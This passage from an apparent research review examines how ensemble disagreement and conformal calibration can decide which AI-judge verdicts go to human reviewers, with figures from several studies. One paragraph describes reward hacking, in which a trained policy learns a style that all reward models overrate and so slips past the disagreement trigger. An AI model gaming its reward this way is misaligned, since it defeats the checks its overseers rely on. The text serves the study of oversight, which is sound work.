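*SCOPE* shows that actual abstention can far exceed the minimum. On MT-Bench, the smallest judge was wrong on 26.2% of comparisons when it had to decide them all, so it needed to abstain on at least 18%, but it abstained on 75%. On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter judge had an error rate of 10.6% and a minimum abstention rate of 0.7%, and it abstained on 1.7%. An operator can estimate μ from a few hundred labels to check whether the target is realistic before collecting thousands for calibration.

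Combining scores may not help much. Kotte trained a simple model to combine several confidence scores for language-model outputs, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. The average AUROC rose by only 0.004 across 34 configurations, and whenever the combined score met a target, at least one individual score had met it too. An operator who tries this with disagreement and entropy has to fit the combination on labeled cases outside the calibration set, because a score fitted to that set will look better there than on new cases.

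### A gap in the guarantee

The example of 12% errors also shows the gap in the argument for *SCOPE*. Suppose every case has a different disagreement score, but the score is unrelated to the errors, so the ensemble is wrong on 12% of cases at every level. All cases are exchangeable. The rule now tests hundreds of thresholds, and some may pass by luck. The ensemble has a 28% chance of being right on all 10 of the least disputed calibration cases, which is enough to pass. In a large calibration set, at least one threshold passes about two thirds of the time. When that happens, the system accepts some new cases, usually a small share, and is wrong on 12% of them, which exceeds the guaranteed maximum of 10%.

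The argument fails because the method fits the threshold to the calibration cases alone, so the new case isn't interchangeable with them once the threshold is fixed. This doesn't matter for some measures of error. For example, accepted errors as a share of all cases cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter, and the standard proof relies on that. The error measure in *SCOPE* can rise or fall, because a stricter threshold may remove correct verdicts.

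Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyzes almost the same rule, without the extra 1, and finds that the guarantee depends on how stable the threshold is. Sort the cases by confidence and let K be the largest number of places that the threshold moves when any one case is left out. The expected excess of accepted errors over the allowance, as a share of all cases, is then at most

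2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

With α = 10%, 1,000 calibration cases and an average K of 5, this is 0.9% of all cases. If the system accepts half of all cases, the accepted error rate could be as high as 11.8%. K is small when the score ranks mistakes well. It is large when the error rate stays close to α over a wide range of thresholds, which can happen when shared errors are spread evenly across levels of disagreement.

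Other methods give a weaker guarantee. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses the same measure of error but guarantees the limit only as the calibration set becomes very large. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) prove that the excess over the limit is at most on the order of √(log m / n) when the method chooses among m thresholds. This bound is tighter when the method tests a few thresholds, as in the 400-case example, than when it tests every possible one.

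In practice the gap seems small when the score is reasonable. The average error stayed below the target in every main experiment in *SCOPE*, and *LEC* reports an average error of 4.97% against a target of 5% for one model. But a disagreement score may be much worse than the scores in those experiments, so an operator should check the threshold on a second set of labeled cases before relying on it.

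### Calibrating a panel of judges

In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) apply conformal calibration to several judges at once. They built a test set of 1,800 pairs of responses to emotional-support conversations, social chats and short dialogues from English exams, and three people labeled every pair. Each of three language-model judges votes for a response if its preference is strong enough and otherwise abstains. The system accepts a verdict that at least two judges support.

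The table compares a single judge with a panel, which is one model run three times with different prompts and random seeds. The target was 10%, and the two error columns are for the panel.

| Conversations | Coverage, single judge | Coverage, panel | Accepted errors as a share of all pairs | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 81.5% | 97.3% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Social chat | 34.6% | 49.5% | 9.7% | 19.6% |
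| Exam dialogues | 46.3% | 56.6% | 8.2% | 14.5% |

Voting raised coverage on all three. Cheng and colleagues, like Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, count accepted errors as a share of all pairs, and every result meets the target on that measure. The last column divides this share by coverage to give the error rate among accepted verdicts, which was about a fifth on social chats. "Risk below 10%" therefore doesn't mean that fewer than 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong.

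In a panel of different models, a preference strength of 0.05 from one model can be equivalent to 0.20 from another, so if they share one threshold, the model with the narrower range almost never votes. Cheng and colleagues first calibrate each judge separately to find the ratios between their thresholds, then multiply all the thresholds by a common factor and calibrate the joint vote. On social chats, this raised the mixed panel's coverage from 36.4% to 46.2%, still below the 49.5% for one model run three times.

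Calibrating each judge separately and then counting votes did not work, because accepted errors rose to between 11.8% and 15.4% of all pairs, although coverage was higher. An operator therefore has to calibrate the whole decision as it will run, including how the ensemble combines its members. The joint method still has a small flaw, because it takes the ratios from the same cases it later uses for calibration. A separate set of labels for the ratios would fix this.

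The study assigns no penalty to abstention and does not specify how human review should work. At 46.2% coverage, reviewers would have to decide more than half of the social-chat pairs, and the guarantee does not limit how many they get wrong.

### Training the policy changes the cases

A calibration set represents the policy's outputs only as they were when people labeled them. Further training changes the outputs, which breaks exchangeability. Reward hacking is the worst case because it can raise the error rate without sending more outputs to review. Suppose 9% of accepted outputs are errors at calibration, and the policy then learns a style that every reward model overrates. If this style spreads to 20% of accepted outputs, the ensemble is wrong on all of them, and the error rate on the rest stays at 9%, the overall rate rises to about 27%. The reward models still agree on these outputs,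 so disagreement stays below the threshold and the outputs are accepted without review.

Best-of-n selection also favors overrated responses, even without training. If the service releases the highest-scoring of 64 responses, the calibration cases have to go through the same selection.

The effect of a shift depends on its kind. Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some chatbots and tested on responses from others, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets, for example from trivia questions to real search queries, and the accepted error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases, so even a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have had to reject at least a third of the cases to meet a 10% target. Neither study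 tested the shift that matters most for reward models, which occurs when a policy is trained against the model that judges it.

### Averages and wrong labels

Even without distribution shift, the guarantee covers only the accepted cases as a whole. Suppose the 100 least disputed cases contain 12 wrong verdicts and the next 100 contain 4. The first group alone fails the rule in *SCOPE*, but the two groups together pass, with 16 errors in 200 cases. The system would then accept all 200, even though the operator could have found that the first group has a 12% error rate. The binomial test would have stopped at the first group and accepted nothing.

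Calibrating separately for each important group, such as long responses or medical questions, avoids this but requires more labels. If 6% of a group's verdicts are wrong, 100 accepted cases would contain about 6 errors, more than the 5 the binomial test allows. A sample of 200 would be enough, since it would contain about 12 errors and the test allows 14. The operator also has to know in advance which groups matter.

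As with random audits, the result depends on the accuracy of the labels. Random labeling mistakes usually just lead to unnecessary reviews, but a bias that the labelers share with the reward models can break the guarantee, and no conformal method can correct for it. If 15% of the verdicts are wrong but the labelers make the same mistake on 6% of all cases, the measured error rate is 9% and the threshold passes.

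### Keeping the threshold up to date

The simplest response to distribution shift is to recalibrate. Cheng and colleagues suggest tracking each judge's threshold over a moving window of recent cases and recalibrating when the ratios between the judges change. Calculating those thresholds requires human labels for the recent cases, which are the expensive part, although Cheng and colleagues call the method cheap because it needs no training. The ratios could also stay the same while all the judges get worse together.

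Online methods adjust the threshold after every case. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops the exchangeability assumption and allows an opponent to choose each question after seeing the system's earlier behavior. When the system answers, it receives feedback on whether the answer was right, such as a user's thumbs-up. That feedback also applies to every looser threshold, because each would have accepted the same answer, so the method can use one response to update many thresholds.

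The guarantee applies over the long run and tightens slowly as the number of questions grows. For a stream of 30,000 questions, 1,000 candidate thresholds and a system that answers half the time, the formula guarantees with 90% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is at most about 14 percentage points above the target. With a 10% target, the guaranteed limit is therefore about 24%.

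The measured results were much better than that, though not always within the target. In a simulated conversation between AI agents, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions. The target was 10%, and the error rate without abstention was 19%. Another test mixed questions from an easier and a harder dataset. When 20% came from the harder one, the overall error rate was 7% to 8%, below the 10% target, but about 16% to 21% of the accepted answers to the harder questions were wrong. When 80% came from the harder one, the overall rate rose to between 11% and 14%. Most of the feedback came from a small language model that agreed with people on about 92% of a sample of answers, so its own error rate was close to the one the method was meant to control.

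Kotte proves that feedback on accepted cases alone can't support a stronger guarantee. If the cases can change in any way, the first ones accepted after a change may all be wrong, and the errors show up only afterward. So no method that sometimes accepts cases can guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the error rate will stay below the target at every moment. A monitor given the right answer to every case, including those it rejected, stayed within the target in all 16 dataset transfers, but this requires people to label every case, which makes a trigger for review unnecessary.

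A more basic problem is that reviewers routinely label the disputed outputs, but the online method needs feedback on the accepted ones. Random audits can supply the missing labels. If the operator draws the audit sample from all outputs before applying the trigger, the sample can also be used directly as a new calibration set. Auditing 200 cases a day would produce a 400-case set in two days.

That is fast enough for a service that updates its policy every few months, but not for reinforcement learning, which can change the policy many times in an hour. During training, the operator can still use disagreement to choose cases for review, but shouldn't claim an error rate for the cases that pass. The operator should calibrate once training stops, using outputs from the final policy and the selection procedure that the service will use.

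## Does sending flagged cases to a better judge improve the outcome?

Calibration can limit errors in the cases an ensemble decides alone, but the outcome of flagged cases depends on the judge who receives them. In the closest direct test, Xu and colleagues sent uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge and checked whether this worked better than sending the same number at random. The stronger judge was a language model rather than a person, and the uncertainty came from a single preference model rather than the variance of an ensemble.

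### A stronger model as the judge

The preference model, which predicts margins directly, is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues trained it on 6,766 human-labeled pairs. When its uncertainty about a new pair exceeded a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before answering, judged the pair instead.

The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark in which differences in style can distract from differences in content.

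| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
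| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to a better judge achieved about two thirds of the improvement from sending every pair, while random routing achieved less than a fifth. On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 27% achieved 43% of the possible improvement, compared with 27% for random routing.

The gains depended on how much better the judge was than the preference model. On RM-Bench's math pairs, the preference model was right 59.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 95.7%, so almost any call to the judge was worthwhile. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the judge was only 1.7 percentage points better, and random routing beat uncertainty routing at the largest budget, 91.6% to 90.0%. On ordinary chat, the judge alone was slightly worse than the preference model, but the combination reached 98.3%, well above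 either. This can happen when the two make different mistakes, which learning to defer tries to exploit.

Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. Processing RewardBench took 540 seconds when the most uncertain 24% of pairs went to the judge, and 361 seconds when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. Random routing could send 42.5% of pairs to the judge in 540 seconds, but its accuracy was still 1.5 points lower. People probably also need more time for flagged cases, so a review budget based on the number of cases may underestimate the work.

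### Smaller gains after reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a policy. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and the training signal for a response was the average of its margins against the other three. When DeepSeek-R1 judged a pair, its verdict replaced the predicted margin with 2 for a win, −2 for a loss or 0 for a tie. A response with predicted margins of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 would have a signal of 0.4. If the judge reversed the last comparison, that margin would become −2 and the signal would fall to −0.4, so training would discourage the response instead of encouraging it.

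One test was Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with those of an early GPT-4 model. The starting model won 24.5% of these comparisons, and a policy trained without the judge won 28.1%.

| Approximate share of pairs sent | Win rate, uncertainty routing | Win rate, random routing |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

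Uncertainty routing was ahead each time, but the confidence intervals of about ±2 points overlap. Random routing with the fewest calls did worse than no routing. A better judge shouldn't make the policy worse, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that routing corrects verdicts, but only weak evidence that it produces a better policy.

### Measuring distance from the training data

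The uncertainty measure is a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP). It grows as a new pair becomes less like the training data. Spectral normalization limits how far a layer of the network can stretch its input, which helps keep distances between internal representations meaningful. The final layer converts the representation of each pair into a list of 4,096 numbers, φ. The uncertainty is then

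u = √(1 + λ φᵀCφ), where C = [τI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ]⁻¹

The sum runs over the training pairs, pᵢ is the model's preference probability for pair i, and I is the identity matrix. Xu and colleagues set λ to 10 and τ to 0.001. Each training pair makes φᵀCφ smaller for new pairs with similar features.

Suppose φ has length 1, and each training pair either matches the new pair's features exactly or has nothing in common with them. If the model gives every matching pair a probability of 0.5, each one adds 0.25 to the sum. With 100 matching pairs, φᵀCφ is about 0.04 and u is 1.18. With 25, u is 1.61. The benchmark experiments used thresholds from 1.30 to 1.45, so the new pair would go to the judge with 25 matches but not with 100.

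This measure doesn't depend on whether several models agree. Few training examples resemble the 100-word summary in the earlier example, so the measure could flag it even though all three reward models overrated it.

Xu and colleagues did not test this, since they had no ensemble to compare with and no outputs from a policy that had learned to exploit one. Their most relevant results are on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the worse response. The preference model was right on 44.9% of these pairs, and a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, on 46.6%. Both did worse than guessing, which suggests they share a bias toward certain styles. When the judge received the most uncertain 11% of the whole benchmark, accuracy on the hard part rose to 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for random routing. When it received 44%, the figures were 65.3% and 59.1%. Routing by distance helped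 find these errors, but not by much at a volume a human team could handle.

A distance measure also can't detect errors that the reward model learned from its training data. If labelers often rewarded polished formatting, a wrong answer with polished formatting may closely resemble thousands of training examples and get a low uncertainty score.

### Sending labels to people

Xu and colleagues leave human annotators to future work. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar division of labor with human labels. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. If GPT-4o's choice scores much higher than the other response, that suggests the label is right. If it scores much lower, the method reverses the label automatically. Humans relabel a batch of the remaining doubtful pairs, the reward model trains again, and the cycle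 repeats.

Human labels for a selected 6% of a conversation dataset raised accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, labeling a selected 7% of the examples raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen examples produced about a sixteenth of the gain on conversations and about a fifth of the gain on summaries.

But the experiment only simulated human review, using labels from existing datasets. The researchers first reversed the labels that a reward model trained on the full set contradicted, which were 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. This made the labels unusually easy for a reward model to learn. The corrected labels also defined the right answers, so the simulated reviewer never made a mistake.

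The retraining method also accounts for much of the gain. *RLTHF* counts each human label four times and leaves out many of the doubtful GPT-4o labels. Without those two steps, five rounds of targeted labels raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%. The random baseline apparently used neither step, so comparing it with the full method doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right cases.

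In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tested whether it helps to separate a judge's ignorance from real disagreement among people. A language model predicted how 100 annotators had divided on each of 3,113 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The method treats each prediction as a few human labels and adds the real labels to it. For example, a predicted 80–20 split worth five labels counts as four votes to one. Adding five real votes that split two to three makes the total six to four, or 60%.

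When 10% of the questions could be sent for another label, choosing them by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing them by entropy. However, choosing the questions with the fewest existing labels did about as well as using epistemic uncertainty. The result is therefore limited evidence about new outputs from a policy, which have no labels yet. To rank those, the method would have to recognize which cases are unfamiliar to the judge, and the real data barely tested that ability. Lail also used stored labels instead of live reviewers.

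The best evidence involving people comes from fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. This supports the general idea of a trigger for human review, but the signal was again not ensemble variance.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends doubtful content-moderation decisions to human moderators. Its cost formula assumes that moderators catch every mistake sent to them, and it sets the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of a missed mistake. By the break-even rule described earlier, review is then worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake exceeds 64%, even with perfect moderators. If moderators were wrong 10% of the time, the threshold would be 74%, and if they were wrong 36% of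 the time or more, review would never be worthwhile.

No study found so far has used ensemble variance to send cases to live human reviewers and then measured whether the final decisions improved. The case for the full system therefore depends on combining separate results about routing and about reviewers.

### Are people more accurate on the flagged cases?

Agreement between reviewers gives a rough idea of their accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each of two reviewers finds it with probability a, independently of the other. They agree with probability

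A = a² + (1 − a)², which gives a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites human agreement of 81% on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena. Under these assumptions, individual reviewers would be right about 89% and 78% of the time. Those figures are for ordinary comparisons, and flagged ones are probably harder. Jung and colleagues found that people agreed with the majority less often on cases where the system abstained.

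Expert work can be even harder to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a language model. It estimates that researchers match the benchmark's expert labels 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. This seems to suggest that an operator should send disputed proposals to people.

But the 77% applies only to pairs with a clear preference. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if a researcher reported strong confidence after discussing the proposals with a colleague and scored one at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%. A disagreement trigger tends to select the unclear cases that this filter removes, so 53% may be the better guide.

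If an ensemble is wrong on 37% of its disputed cases, as the nine-judge panel described earlier was, reviewers with 89% accuracy would reduce the error rate on those cases to 11%, but reviewers with 62% accuracy would leave it about the same, at 38%. A majority vote of three reviewers with 62% accuracy would be right about 68% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but it would require three times as many reviews.

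In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared model-written proposals with ones derived from published papers. They were unanimous on only 5% to 12% of pairs. Three people choosing at random between a win, a loss and a tie would be unanimous about 11% of the time. A single reviewer's verdict on such a pair would be weak evidence of which proposal was better.

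More time can resolve some of these disagreements. The researchers in *TASTE* had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. In their analysis of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. Extra reading time probably wouldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

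After discussion, overall agreement was 49%, slightly lower than before. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence afterward, but these were fewer than a fifth of the total. An operator could still use reported confidence to decide which human verdicts to accept and which to send to a second reviewer.

Developers rarely publish the figures needed to check any of this. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most don't report agreement between annotators in their methods sections. Comparing reviewers with an ensemble is also difficult. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when raters disagree, testing against their pooled label often makes language-model judges appear to match or surpass people. A fair comparison needs reviewers whose votes did not help set the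 pooled label.

### What reviewers see

A reviewer who sees the ensemble's verdict may simply accept it. Jain and colleagues found that showing people an AI assistant's explanation, confidence and label led them to rely on it too much. Showing them only search results and evidence still improved their accuracy and led to more appropriate trust. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes that persuasive explanations could lead raters to defer every time, which would remove the benefit of involving a person.

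As in a random audit, reviewers should record a verdict before they see the ensemble's scores. The interface can still provide sources, test results or the relevant policy. If it must show the models' arguments, it should show them for both responses, since showing only the majority's arguments would encourage reviewers to repeat the majority's verdict.

### Lowering the reward or dropping the case

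Developers can also respond to disagreement without a better judge, for example by lowering the reward for disputed responses, as the conservative ensembles described earlier do. In best-of-n selection, the user still gets an answer because the system picks another candidate. But the first experiment by Banerjee and Gopalan suggested that this approach also rejects good responses that some ensemble members underrate.

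Dropping a disputed response avoids both rewarding and punishing it. In *Judging the Judges*, two language models rated a small Qwen policy's answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. If their ratings differed by more than a set fraction of the scale, the answer received the average reward of the undisputed answers to the same prompt. The training method learns from how far each answer's reward is from that average, so the disputed answer had no effect on the policy.

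The table gives the scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Test and judges | Better of the two judges alone | Both judges, nothing dropped | Both judges, disputed answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.338 | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| HealthBench, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | 0.339 | 0.330 | 0.364 |
| GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | 0.400 | 0.372 | 0.412 |

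Dropping disputed answers improved all three ensembles. The ensembles in the second and third rows also give more weight to the judge whose rating was more certain. On GPQA Diamond, the best single judge tested scored 0.406. The ensemble scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant across five training runs.

The medical result depended heavily on the threshold. With the Gemini and DeepSeek judges, on a subset of 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 when the rule dropped 2% of answers, 0.330 when it dropped 5%, and 0.251 when it dropped 14%. Dropping only 2% should hardly change the policy, so scores may vary by several points between training runs, and the improvement from dropping 5% could be partly luck.

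Dropping a case also discards the correct judge's verdict. In one example, the rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The policy's answer argued the opposite. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. The rule dropped the answer, so the policy received no penalty for a clear violation that a person with the rubric could have confirmed quickly. *Judging the Judges* acknowledges that the rule could also drop an answer when only one judge notices a safety problem.

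Most of the disagreement in those later runs arose because one judge was consistently stricter than the other. The rule dropped about 25% of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those dropped. Putting the two judges' ratings on a common scale might have removed many of these disagreements and left fewer answers for people to review.

Suppose 60 of 100 disputed responses are good and 40 are bad. Lowering the reward for all 100 gives the policy the right signal about the 40 bad ones and the wrong signal about the 60 good ones. Dropping all 100 gives it no signal. Reviewers with 78% accuracy would judge 78 correctly and 22 incorrectly. Reviewers with 62% accuracy would misjudge 38, which may be worse than dropping all the responses.

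Human review would also take much longer than training the policy, which took about an hour. Each medical training run produced 6,400 answers, so dropping 5% removes 320 disputed answers. At six minutes each, reviewing them would take 32 hours.
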